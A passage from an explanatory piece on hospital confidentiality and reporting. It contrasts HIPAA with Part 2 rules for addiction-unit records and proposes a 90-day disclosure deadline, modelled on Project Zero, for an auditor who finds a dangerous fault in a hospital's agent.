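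Part 2 contains no equivalent general exception, so a clerk who reports a billing fault in the addiction unit should leave out anything that identifies a patient. The hospital should give its staff and auditors the name of an agency they may contact and state in their contracts that confidentiality doesn't prevent a lawful report, so that people who find evidence of harm don't have to work out the difference between HIPAA and Part 2 alone.

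Finally, some limits on sharing information should expire. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software supplier 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The hospital could put a similar deadline in its auditor's contract. The auditor would report a dangerous fault to the hospital and its vendor at once, and could warn other users of the agent after the repair or after 90 days, whichever came first. If the agent was still causing harm, she could warn them immediately. The patients' names would stay confidential after the deadline, since other hospitals don't need them to avoid the same mistake.
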